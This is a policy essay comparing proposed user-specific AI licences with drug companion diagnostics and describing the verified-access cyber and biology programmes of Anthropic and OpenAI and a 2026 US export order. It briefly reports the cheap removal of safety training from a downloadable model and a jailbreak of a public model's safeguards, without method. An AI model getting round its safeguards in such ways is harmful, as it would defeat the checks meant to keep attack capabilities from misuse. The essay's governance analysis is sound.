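US Senators Romney, Reed, Moran and King came closest to proposing such a licence in April 2024. Their proposal, which AGORA's *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) reproduces, would require developers of the largest models to obtain a federal licence before release. The licensing body would examine a model's safeguards against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear risks, then decide how widely the developer could share it. A low-risk model could be open source, while a riskier one might be released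 only to "vetted customers" or for limited public use. The senators did not describe how to vet customers, and the proposal did not become law.

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, would have regulators sort AI systems into three tiers. Anyone could use the least capable systems, users of many in the middle tier would have to identify themselves, and only vetted organisations could use the most capable. Toh and Jain represent access by a number X, which runs from 0 (nobody has it) to 1 (anyone can download it anonymously), and let the regulator set a maximum tolerable risk:

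permitted access = the largest X for which expected risk ≤ maximum risk

To tell a thousand hospital security teams from a thousand criminals, a regulator needs a definition of the group and a reliable way to recognise its members. A single number for the breadth of access would be the same for both. Toh and Jain do not specify a test.

Other proposals set requirements for users. *The AI Driver's Licence* would require people to take an online course and pass an exam before using any advanced system, and require suppliers to check that they had. Because one qualification would cover every such system, it could not reflect the evidence on any one of them. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) would require credentials for particular requests, so a user who asked about viral surface proteins might need a biosafety certification. Under a licence modelled on the companion diagnostic,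 the developer would also have to show a regulator that the certification sorts users well enough to make the system safe to supply.

### The parts of the licence

A licence tied to a user test would be a form of approval regulation, which *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines as a possible model for frontier AI. The regulator would judge two sets of test results, one for the AI system and one for the test that decides who may use it.

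Suppose a developer has a model that can find unknown software flaws and write working attacks without human help. The developer wants to supply it to people who defend computer networks. The terms in the right-hand column are invented.

| Part | Trastuzumab | Hypothetical cyber licence |
|---|---|---|
| Regulated unit | An antibody made to a fixed specification | One version of the model with its safeguards and tools, hosted by the developer |
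| Indication | Breast and stomach cancers that are HER2-positive | Organisations that defend networks, for finding and fixing flaws in systems they own or have written permission to test |
| Eligibility test | Staining or hybridisation of a tumour sample | Checks on the organisation, the named user and the target system |
| Validation study | Accuracy studies and the drug's own trials | Sham applications, then a monitored pilot |
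| Gatekeeper | The prescriber, with a laboratory's report | An accredited verifier decides, and the developer enforces the decision at each login |
| Labelling | Limits the approved use to patients who test positive | States the group, the use, the type of test and its error rates |
| Harm reporting | Reports of adverse events | Reports of misuse, near misses, stolen access and wrongful refusals |
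| Updates | A significant change to the test needs a new submission | Changes agreed in advance may go ahead, and others need a new review |
| Withdrawal | The FDA can take the drug off the market | The regulator can suspend a user, an organisation or the whole licence |

The regulated product is harder to define for AI than for drugs. An antibody stays the same after approval, but Carpenter and Ezell note that developers and others can change a model's behaviour by training it further, or by adding software that lets it use tools and carry out long tasks. Incident reports on one version may then be of little use in judging another. The licence therefore covers the model and its added software together, and the developer keeps the model on its own computers. The licence could not cover a model that users download, because users could alter it. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers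 removed the safety training from a large downloadable model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, using less than $200 of computing.

Developers may eventually make the package more precise. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes a training method that isolates dual-use knowledge, such as virology or cybersecurity, so that a developer can supply different versions of one model to different users. The largest model in its experiments had 5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and frontier models are far larger.

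Because authorisation depends on the target, the indication must name a use as well as a group. The indication also determines which defenders benefit. The IAPS think-tank report *Asymmetry by Design* recommends restricting the riskiest cyber capabilities to selected defenders. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, in *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, warn that existing company schemes appear to involve large technology firms more than federal agencies and critical infrastructure operators. They add that many hospitals and utilities lack the staff and money to use such a model well. A licence could admit these organisations but would not give them those resources.

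The eligibility test in the hypothetical licence has three steps. The verifier first confirms that the organisation exists and does defensive work, then that the named person works there. Finally, the organisation proves that it controls the target system, for example by placing a code on it, or provides the owner's signed permission. This last step tests authorisation almost directly, while the first two provide indirect evidence of good intent.

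The validation study could be modelled on medical regulation. According to the UK government's *AI Airlock AI In Vitro Diagnostics Simulation Report*, a diagnostic's maker has to show analytical performance (the test measures accurately), clinical performance (it works in real clinical settings) and scientific validity (what it measures is associated with the condition). To check the eligibility test's accuracy, the developer could hire people to submit sham applications with forged papers or front companies, and recruit genuine defenders to apply too. The test's specificity is the share of sham applications that the verifier rejects, and its sensitivity is the share of genuine defenders that the verifier admits.

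If the verifier rejects all 300 hired impostors, the regulator can be about 95 per cent confident that the verifier would admit fewer than 1 in 100. A verifier that admitted 1 in 100 would have about a 5 per cent chance of rejecting 300 in a row (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). This holds only for impostors about as resourceful as the hired ones.

A pilot would show how the test performs in practice. The UK government's *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report*, which concerms medical AI, recommends designing such studies around realistic conditions and planning later monitoring from the start. If 600 admitted users worked for six months with no known misuse, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 200, so the next 600 users might include three who misuse the model. The FDA might accept three serious reactions among 600 cancer patients, but three people with a tool that can break into company networks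 could harm many others. The pilot's count would also leave out any misuse that nobody detected.

The licence has no good substitute for the prescriber. Carpenter and Ezell argue that drug approval relies on the medical profession to regulate how doctors use approved products, and on the courts, where injured patients can sue. They find that similar institutions for AI are still at an early stage. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) adds that doctors and insurers can refuse to recommend or pay for a drug they think useless, which protects patients when the regulator has been too lenient. An AI company earns money from every customer it admits, so the hypothetical licence has an independent verifier decide whom to admit. But the verifier would see mainly documents and could not observe users as a doctor does when examining a patient and following the treatment.

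Checking eligibility at each login also makes the licence stricter than a companion diagnostic, which leaves doctors free to prescribe off-label. The developer would breach its licence if it supplied an ineligible user. In that respect the licence resembles a strict REMS.

The labelling would name a type of test, as drug labelling does, so that no single verifier controlled access. It would also state where the model tends to fail, such as on certain kinds of industrial equipment. The developer could not advertise the model to anyone outside the licensed group.

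Harm reporting already has some basis in law. California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws that cover incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), a study of how FDA methods might apply to AI, would extend reporting to near misses and to companies that build products on someone else's model. Reporting under the cyber licence would also cover wrongful refusals. Otherwise, if a hospital failed the test and criminals later broke into its network through a flaw the model could have found, nobody would connect the break-in to the refusal.

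The Ada Lovelace Institute wants developers to document planned and foreseeable updates in advance. The cyber licence might let the developer tighten a safeguard immediately and notify the regulator afterwards, but require a new review if a change raised the model's success rate in attack tests above an agreed limit. The review would also cover the eligibility test, because a test strict enough for a model that helps a skilled attacker may be too lax for one that can run the whole attack.

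A hosted model is easier to withdraw than a drug, because the developer can cut off a user within minutes. The Ada Lovelace Institute recommends that developers and hosting companies be required to restrict, suspend or retire a model that proves harmful. But a defender may have come to depend on the model, so the licence could allow a short period of supervised use where immediate suspension would leave important systems exposed.

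### Protecting users and protecting other people

The FDA uses companion diagnostics to protect the patient who takes the test, and a regulator could protect some AI users in the same way. A companion app, which simulates a friend or partner, might be acceptable for most adults but not for minors or people in a mental health crisis. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), an evaluation of such apps, calls for safety assessments before they go on sale, citing psychological vulnerability and documented harm. A licence could also require a test of the user's age or current risk. The regulator would weigh the benefits and harms of access for each group, as the FDA does with a drug. Excluding competent adults for their own good is harder to defend than excluding children, because it overrides the adults' judgement.

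The cyber licence protects people other than the user, and drug law offers no ready justification for that. HER2-negative patients have little to gain from trastuzumab, but a criminal would gain a good deal from the model, and so would many honest applicants who cannot prove their honesty. The reason for excluding them has to be the danger to others, which governments already use to justify restricting firearms. According to *The AI Driver's Licence*, gun buyers in Switzerland need no safety training but do undergo background checks.

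A government that excludes people to protect others should have to show that the danger is serious, that exclusion reduces it and that a milder measure would not work as well. Honest applicants who are refused lose access for other people's benefit, which strengthens their claim to reasons and an appeal. Drug regulators also occasionally protect someone other than the patient. The isotretinoin programme aims to prevent birth defects, but it does so through a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) rather than a companion diagnostic.

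A user test cannot remove dangers that are the same whoever uses the system. MIRI, a research institute that studies catastrophic AI risk, argued in its *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) that increasingly autonomous systems could be catastrophic even in the hands of well-meaning people. AI Now Institute points out that organisations often buy AI systems to use on other people, such as job applicants or borrowers. An employer could pass an eligibility test and still use the system in ways that harm applicants, so the licence would have to restrict the use as well as the user.

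### How it differs from other controls

Most proposals for approval regulation would approve a system for everyone. *Certified Safe* (2024), for example, would require approval before large-scale training and again before deployment. If a model is safe for some users and dangerous with others, the regulator then has to either refuse it or release it to all of them. A user-specific licence would let the regulator limit deployment to the users for whom the model is safe.

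A professional licence belongs to a person and covers many products, as a doctor's licence covers many drugs. A pass for the cyber model would not entitle its holder to use a different model. Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?* describes a proposal to license clinical AI itself, much as states license doctors and nurses, with the AI working under supervision. Such a licence would certify the system's competence without testing its users.

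Banks check who their customers are and watch for suspicious transactions. A verifier could use the same methods, but knowing applicants' names does not show that they have permission to attack a network. Also, no regulator has tested whether these checks make a particular bank product safe to supply.

Export licences depend on the item, its destination and the recipient, and mainly serve national security and foreign policy. They were designed for goods and technology that move, and according to an essay in the Harvard Law Review, they are an awkward fit for access to a hosted model. Nationality is also a poor guide to whether someone defends networks or attacks them.

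In a staged release, a developer starts with a few users and admits more as it learns. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reported that OpenAI would at first supply GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of entities vetted by the US government. The early users need not differ from later ones in any way that matters for safety, because the developer is limiting numbers while it looks for problems. The hypothetical licence would instead keep the user group restricted until new evidence supports a wider indication. Both arrangements rely on structured access, in which people use a model through a controlled service without receiving a copy. Shevlane, who described this approach in *Structured access* (2022), noted that governments could regulate access decisions that developers now make alone.

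### Five premises

The case for a licence tied to a user test depends on five premises:

1. Access to the AI system has different effects in different groups, and the difference is large enough to justify treating them differently.
2. A gatekeeper can identify the groups with acceptably few errors, at a cost that applicants can bear.
3. The test stays valid once access depends on it. A tumour cannot change its HER2 level to qualify for trastuzumab, but a person can forge a letter of permission or take a job to get one.
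4. Access does not leak to people outside the group. Users can share accounts, thieves can steal them, and anyone can copy an attack that the model has written.
5. Approving the system and the test together works better than the alternatives, such as stronger safeguards for everyone or regular audits of developers.

If the AI's effects do not differ between user groups, the test does not tell those groups apart, or many excluded people get access anyway, the licence shuts people out while protecting few others. Even if it works as intended, its burdens could outweigh its benefits. For trastuzumab, the FDA has to establish that the drug's effects differ between patient groups and that the test is accurate, but it has little reason to worry that patients will fake a tumour or pass an infusion on to someone else.

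### The debate over an FDA for AI

Joint approval can beat the alternatives only if approval regulation suits AI at all. People have argued about this for years under the name "an FDA for AI". The Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed 20 experts and concluded that the most capable models are at least as complex as the FDA's highest-risk class of medical devices, and newer. It recommended that developers prove their models safe before sale. Connor Dunlop, who co-wrote the study, said in *An FDA for AI?* (Hendrix, 2023) that the UK's AI institute had been promised early access to models but had to find the risks itself. An approval requirement would put that burden on the developer. *He Helped Create Modern AI* (Shibu, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, also called for FDA-style approval in October 2026.

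The AI Now Institute took no position on whether a new agency is needed, but found two lessons in the FDA's history that favour a licence for a defined group and use. Regulators have to assess a product's benefits as well as its harms to judge whether the risk is worth taking. They can also do this more easily for an application with a specific purpose than for a general-purpose model, whose possible harms nobody can list in advance. For example, a regulator could measure how many flaws the cyber model helps hospitals fix, but there is no comparable measure for a chatbot that people use for everything from homework to legal advice.

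Critics reply that delays in approval also cause deaths. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* gives the example of propranolol, a heart drug that the FDA approved in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and did not approve for high blood pressure until 1978. Experts quoted there estimate that this and related delays caused thousands of deaths a year. A user-specific licence answers part of this objection, because defenders could use a model while the regulator was still deciding about public access. But it would also make it easy for the regulator to postpone wider access indefinitely.

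The Cato Institute fears that large companies would capture an AI regulator and that politicians would use it to punish firms they disliked. The Ada Lovelace Institute accepts that high compliance costs could favour large firms and that regulators may rely too heavily on industry expertise. A politicised regulator would have still more power if it approved users as well as models. The US administration has disclaimed mandatory licensing, but the Center for American Progress argues that its actions together amount to a licensing regime. Cato considers the present US arrangement worse in some respects than a formal FDA-style process. It notes that a law passed by Congress would require officials to publish their reasons and allow appeals.

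The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommends regulating large AI developers as companies, because rules for particular models or uses may miss the most serious risks. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standards and audits to a regulator under White House control. Neither approach settles who should have access to a model that is safe only for some users, so a government could combine either with a user test. Audits might even achieve much of what a licence would if developers already ran good tests and auditors could check them.

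Carpenter and Ezell approach the debate by asking what made approval regulation workable for drugs. They identify six conditions:

- regulators can identify the product;
- they can identify the firms that make it;
- tests can detect and measure its risks;
- regulators can see whether firms carry out those tests;
- they can see when firms develop or sell new products;
- the industry and the institutions around it, such as the medical profession, make all this manageable.

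Carpenter and Ezell find that drug regulation fits frontier AI poorly in several places, above all in measuring catastrophic risk and enforcing the rules. Toxicologists know that many drugs strain the liver, and they have standard ways to measure the damage and estimate how often it will occur. AI evaluators often cannot list the possible harms, let alone estimate their probabilities. They can have experts attack a model to look for flaws, but these tests tend to cover only the dangers people have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare them to the financial stress tests before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

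Cyber capability is easier to measure than most capabilities, because an evaluator can count how often a model breaks into a test network. The hypothetical licence is therefore more likely to meet the testing condition than a licence for all uses of a model. But the user test would also need its own standards and assessors. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which reviewed a regulatory framework proposed by OpenAI, found that the measurement methods, thresholds and assessor institutions still had to be built even for the AI systems themselves.

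Enforcement after approval is difficult even in medicine. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. The drugs' makers had promised 85 follow-up studies, and five years later they had completed 26. A cyber licence would depend heavily on such promises, because a pilot of a few hundred users cannot rule out rare misuse. The regulator could make renewal conditional on the monitoring data, which would give the developer a stronger reason to collect them.

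Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of approval regulation for AI. The first federal drug law, in 1906, gave the US government no veto over most new medicines, and the FDA developed its present methods over most of a century as pharmacology and statistics improved. AI regulators might likewise begin with registration and incident reports and add a veto when their tests are good enough. The FDA gained much of its power after disasters, including one in 1937 in which a medicine made with a toxic solvent killed more than 100 people. Carpenter and Ezell warn that AI regulators may not be able to learn from disasters in this way, because the worst harms could be hard to recover from.

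## Programmes that admit only verified users

Anthropic and OpenAI already run private verified-access programmes that resemble the hypothetical cyber licence. Each company gives vetted users capabilities that it withholds from everyone else. It defines a group and a use, tests applicants and monitors the users it admits, but no regulator assesses the test beforehand.

Cyber capabilities help attackers as well as defenders. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the models it sells to everyone have safeguards that block most cyber work. Because these safeguards also obstruct legitimate professionals, Anthropic relaxes some of them for users it has verified.

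### From Project Glasswing to open applications

Anthropic's scheme grew out of Project Glasswing. In early April 2026 the company gave a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to roughly 50 organisations that look after important software, but did not release it to the public. It wanted them to find and fix flaws before attackers obtained models of similar ability. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reported that the company and its partners had found more than ten thousand vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, and that they could no longer check, disclose and patch flaws as fast as they found them. The benefit was probably large, but the count is Anthropic's own and, without a comparison group, doesn't show how many of the flaws the partners would have found with a weaker model.

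Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more partners on 2 June, each of which had to meet the company's security requirements. Anthropic did not yet have a formal application process for Mythos. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reported in June that organisations had spent two months lobbying the company for access.

Meanwhile, Anthropic was running the Cyber Verification Program, which had a single level of access and gave vetted security teams Opus and Sonnet models with reduced safeguards. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced in August that the programme would expand to include Mythos. It also described a way to rely less on checking users. Anthropic believes that the riskiest behaviour occurs when a user can access a model directly and steer it, and that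 the risk is much lower when the user receives only a patch or a security alert. Anthropic therefore put Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code and suggests fixes but does not let the customer prompt Mythos.

In September Anthropic released one model under two names, the publicly available Fable 5.1 and the restricted Mythos 5.1. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the two differ only in their safeguards. Fable 5.1 will look for software flaws but will not write exploits, which are working attacks on them. Applicants for Mythos 5.1 are therefore asking Anthropic to loosen the safeguards on a model already on public sale. In June a US order had barred foreign nationals from two earlier models. Mythos 5.1 was at first open only to a set of US organisations, and Anthropic said it was working with the US government to admit others at home and abroad.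 On 6 October it launched the expanded programme with three tiers.

### The three tiers of the Cyber Verification Program

Most programmers do not need the programme, because Anthropic's public models will review code, patch known flaws and sort security alerts. The limits in the table come from Anthropic's help page *Cyber Verification Program*, which sets out the terms. A red team attacks its own organisation's or a client's systems, with permission, to find weaknesses.

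| Tier | Permitted work | Who may apply | Approved users | Target review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to incidents, analysing malicious software, confirming that suspected flaws are real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit, but an individual's approval covers only that person | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, development of attack tools and exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer because of high demand |
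| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

Every tier forbids mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with a stated malicious intent. Anthropic expects most infrastructure operators to use the lowest tier, and running a power grid does not by itself qualify a company for Specialized Access.

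An individual applicant needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation supplies its legal name, address and registration number. Both describe their security work. For Defense Access, an organisation must also attest that it uses multi-factor authentication and replaces its API keys (the codes that let its software reach the model) at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will require phishing-resistant authentication and stop accepting long-lived keys.

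Red Team Access requires evidence of professional standing, and the evidence needed depends on the type of applicant. A testing firm needs one item in its own name, such as an industry accreditation or a recent credit in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known software flaws. A smaller firm without such an item needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certifications, and a redacted report, statement of work or client reference from the past twelve months.

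A company's in-house red team must document the company's security programme, for example with a current ISO/IEC 27001 certificate or a paid bug bounty programme that has run for at least a year. It must also provide evidence of its skill and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. All applicants at this level attest to further controls, including background checks.

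Much of this evidence concerns competence and reputation. A firm with a credit in the CVE list has shown that it can find flaws, but many attackers can find them too. Anthropic accepts a team's word that it obtains approval for every test, whereas the hypothetical licence would check authorisation for each target. Anthropic does prefer evidence it can verify at the source, such as an entry in a public registry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

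The US government helps review every application for Specialized Access. Applicants must show that they are authorised to test systems such as aircraft software, power grids or the networks that transfer money between banks, and must list what they are unable to do with Red Team Access. Anthropic's terms do not specify which agency is involved or who makes the final decision.

On enterprise accounts, an administrator at the approved organisation acts as a second gatekeeper, assigning access to particular roles or workspaces. For the two upper tiers, the administrator may add only people on the team named in the application. If an organisation using Anthropic's developer console exceeds its limit, all its workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit. On the smaller Team plan, which qualifies only for Defense Access, approval covers every user, whether or not they do security work.

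Anthropic normally retains participants' data so that it can detect misuse, and by default requires human review of cases that its automated checks flag. Organisations already exempt from retention can use the programme for their own work without having their data retained. Anthropic is also preparing a system that lets eligible customers store the data on cloud infrastructure they control and, by default, carry out any human review themselves. This would help firms with strict duties of confidentiality, but the first human review of suspicious activity would fall to the employer of the person under suspicion.

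Approval covers only an organisation's work on its own systems and independent research into flaws. To serve customers, a firm needs a separate approval for each service or product. Anthropic currently accepts two kinds:

- a managed service, in which the firm's staff use Claude and give the customer finished work that they have reviewed;
- a constrained product, a defensive tool whose users cannot direct the model or see its raw output.

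Anthropic does not yet accept products that let customers prompt the model, and it may remove participants that serve customers without approval. A penetration-testing firm, which breaks into clients' networks at their request, therefore needs both Red Team Access and permission for external use before it can use the programme for that work.

A refused applicant keeps access to Anthropic's public models and may reapply after seven days. An applicant who seeks a higher tier but qualifies only for a lower one gets the lower tier in the meantime. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at any time "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. The terms do not provide for an appeal to anyone outside the company.

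### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI's scheme began as Trusted Access for Cyber and is now part of Daybreak, the company's range of cybersecurity products. The scheme has two tiers. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals for defensive work, such as analysing malicious software and checking patches, and is open to individuals and organisations. Daybreak Red covers advanced security assessments and vulnerability research, and includes models specialised for cyber work. Only organisations can apply for Daybreak Red, though OpenAI has made exceptions for some individuals.

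More capable models generally require a higher tier. Users approved for the Blue tier get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol. GPT-6.2 Astra was one of the two models that broke into AISI's hardest simulated network, and it keeps its standard safeguards unless the organisation has Red approval. GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model, needs a further approval. The hypothetical licence would also require a stricter user test for a more dangerous model, but a regulator would decide when the stricter test applies.

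Individual applicants must be at least 18 and have an eligible paid plan. OpenAI checks their identity through the firm Persona, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. The checks include a government ID, bank-style know-your-customer procedures, and signals such as device health.

OpenAI also requires individuals to have a hardware security key, a small device holding a login credential that nobody can copy off it. Existing users had until 1 October 2026 to get one. The identity check ties the account to a real person when access begins, and the key makes it harder for a thief to use the account afterwards. A user who disables the required account security can lose approval and has to verify their identity and apply again.

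For organisations, an administrator approves and submits the application. OpenAI considers the applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". The last criterion lets OpenAI consider how access would benefit others as well as the dangers. OpenAI publishes no scale for measuring this ability, so it has considerable discretion in applying the criterion.

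Participants may work only on systems they own or have explicit permission to test. They may not resell access, build it into a product for customers or share it with anyone outside the organisation. OpenAI directs firms that want to serve customers to a separate partner programme. OpenAI leaves Daybreak off by default, so administrators have to switch it on for particular users or projects.

Individuals who are refused access learn little about why. OpenAI says its support staff cannot override a verification decision or give details of the checks behind it. By contrast, a patient who tests negative for HER2 can ask for the pathology report and have another laboratory examine the sample.

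### Schemes for biologists

The two companies also vet life scientists. Anthropic's public Fable models pass biology research questions to its Opus models. Its Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals access to Mythos with safeguards designed for research and development, while all other safeguards stay in place. Anthropic developed the programme with the US government and had enrolled the first participants by September, but it did not include admission criteria in its announcement.

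In April 2026, OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, a model for life-sciences research, to selected customers, including the drug companies Amgen and Moderna. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reported that OpenAI would reserve access for organizations that work to improve human health, conduct legitimate research and maintain strong security and governance.

OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two tiers, both limited to internal work. Discovery is for everyday tasks such as reviewing literature and planning experiments, and Research is for frontier biology. Discovery users need a further review to move to Research, yet OpenAI monitors Discovery more strictly. It apparently relies more on vetting in Research, which has the most capable models, so a mistake in that review could do more damage.

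A third scheme relaxes the limits on OpenAI's general models for vetted biology organisations. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires the research to fit the institution's mission and restricts the customer's use of the models to the activities in its approved application. The customer must also tell OpenAI of any material change to the information it supplied, name someone responsible for insider threats, and report suspected misuse or unauthorised access within 24 hours. These duties are a basic form of harm reporting, but the reports go to OpenAI, not to a public body. OpenAI can end access at its sole discretion.

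### Comparison with a companion diagnostic

| Part | HER2 test and trastuzumab | Cyber Verification Program | Daybreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defined group | Patients with HER2-positive breast or stomach cancer | Security teams, testing firms and infrastructure operators, plus individual researchers in the lowest tier | Approved organisations, plus verified adults in Blue |
| Stated use | Treatment of those cancers | Authorised security work, within the limits of each tier | Authorised defensive work on systems the user owns or may test |
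| Test | Staining or hybridisation of a tumour sample | Identity or business check, description of the work, professional evidence for Red Team Access | Government ID and device signals for individuals, a review for organisations |
| Gatekeeper | The prescriber, with a laboratory's report | Anthropic, then the customer's administrator | OpenAI, then the customer's administrator |
| Labelling | Approved by the FDA for both products | Terms that Anthropic writes and can revise | Terms that OpenAI writes and can revise |
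| Monitoring | Reports of adverse events, which the FDA can see | Retained data, automated flags and human review | Automated safety checks on requests |
| Outside review | The FDA judges the drug and the test before sale | The US government helps to review Specialized applicants | None in the published terms |
| Published accuracy | Performance data in the test's labelling | None in the programme's terms | None in the help pages |

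The programmes most resemble a companion diagnostic in the first three rows. Like the hypothetical licence, they enforce eligibility more strictly than medicine does, because the company can block an ineligible user.

The companies can also change their tests much faster than the FDA can. Anthropic replaced a single level of access with three in October and scheduled a further change for December. Biometric Update reported a deadline of 1 September for OpenAI's hardware keys, and OpenAI's help page now lists 1 October. The FDA took more than a year to reclassify hybridisation tests. The companies' speed is an advantage for a product whose abilities change every few months, but it also means nobody outside the companies has to agree that a new test is at least as good as the old one.

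### Missing figures on accuracy and misuse

Anthropic and OpenAI give no figures in their programme terms or help pages for applications, refusals, wrongful admissions, wrongful refusals or misuse by approved users. Anthropic does acknowledge that approved users may still find legitimate work blocked. OpenAI discloses that it corrected a technical fault in its verification process and removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts, whose owners had to reapply. It called the fault its own error, but did not say how many accounts were affected or whether any belonged to people it should have refused.

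CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had blocked scientists whose use of its models could have supported weapons development. The episode suggests that a scientific career does not guarantee safe use, but a single case cannot show how often approved users misuse a model.

Publishing only the number of refusals would not show how well a test works. Suppose 10,000 people apply to a programme and the company refuses 1,085. The invented figures below show two ways this could happen.

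| | Few impostors, clumsy test | Many impostors, better test |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine applicants | 9,900 | 9,000 |
| Genuine applicants refused | 990 (10%) | 135 (1.5%) |
| Impostors | 100 | 1,000 |
| Impostors refused | 95 (95%) | 950 (95%) |
| Total refused | 1,085 | 1,085 |
| Impostors admitted | 5 | 50 |

In the first case, most of the people refused are honest, while in the second most are impostors, but ten times as many impostors get in. The company would see the same total in both cases, and could tell them apart only by finding out which applicants were genuine. The sham applications proposed for the hypothetical licence would measure how often the test catches impostors, and a careful review of a random sample of refusals would give some idea of how many were mistaken. Anthropic or OpenAI could commission both studies today without a new law.

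### When the seller runs the test

These programmes differ from companion diagnostics mainly in that one company sells the model, designs the user test, applies it and judges whether it works. The company also holds most of the records that could show its judgement is wrong. Axios observed that selective access lets Anthropic and OpenAI limit dangerous hacking capabilities to defenders while earning money from them, at a time when both companies were considering a stock-market listing.

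This conflict of interest could make a company too lenient or too strict. Each admitted customer brings in revenue, which favours leniency. But if investigators traced a serious attack to an approved user, the scandal could cost the company far more than that customer ever paid. Refusing a small hospital poses little risk to the company, since few people would blame the refusal for a later break-in. A company might therefore be too lenient with large, well-known customers and too strict with obscure ones, which would also affect competition between security firms.

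Some evidence suggests that the companies are not simply seeking profit. OpenAI tells applicants that a purchase or contract does not guarantee approval, and both companies have added security requirements that make their products harder to use. However, OpenAI's biology terms require most customers to cover third parties' claims against OpenAI if someone uses the access in breach of the terms. If the customer can pay, this shifts part of the cost of a bad admission decision from OpenAI to the customer.

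Companies have financial interests in medicine too. GlaxoSmithKline, for example, funded the abacavir trial. But the FDA examines the data before a product can be sold, the drug's maker does not interpret the patient's test or choose who is treated, and the laboratory that runs the test is normally paid whether the result is positive or negative.

The companies have said more about why they restrict access than about why they should be the ones to test applicants. Anthropic says that defenders need the most powerful tools but that releasing the same abilities to everyone would help attackers. OpenAI says that its biology checks help to separate credible, well-governed users from people with no legitimate scientific need. Both arguments would equally support a test run by someone else.

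The practical case for a company-run test is stronger. Only the developer can adjust the safeguards on each account and see suspicious requests as they arrive. Regulators had no comparable test ready when these models appeared, so a company that waited for one would have had to either withhold the capability from defenders or release it to everyone. Anthropic's partners could begin fixing flaws in April because the company chose them directly.

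These advantages justify leaving enforcement with the developer, but they are weaker reasons to let it design the test and judge the results. As in the hypothetical licence, an independent verifier could tell the company which accounts to unlock. Anthropic has partly done this by involving the US government in Specialized Access, the tier with the fewest seats per organisation. A second reviewer may catch mistakes in individual applications, but someone would still have to test the process with applicants whose true status is known to learn how often the two reviewers are wrong.

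## The US order of June 2026 barring foreign nationals from two models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department forbade Anthropic to give foreign nationals access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 without a licence. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. Two weeks later Commerce let named organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the remaining controls.

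### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic had released the two models on 9 June. Like their later 5.1 versions, they were one model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was on public sale, while Mythos 5 went only to a few Project Glasswing partners. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a jailbreak, a way round some of Fable's safeguards, and the government learned of their report.

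The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on a Friday, in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Anthropic had to apply for an "individually-validated license" before giving any foreign national access, and faced criminal and civil penalties if it did not comply, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times. The order applied to foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented a customer suing the government.

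Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". The research firm Gartner, quoted in Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*, said the order was the first time a government had blocked a model that customers were already using.

The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. According to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), an administration official said the government had asked Anthropic to pause the release and turned to export controls when the request failed. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety.

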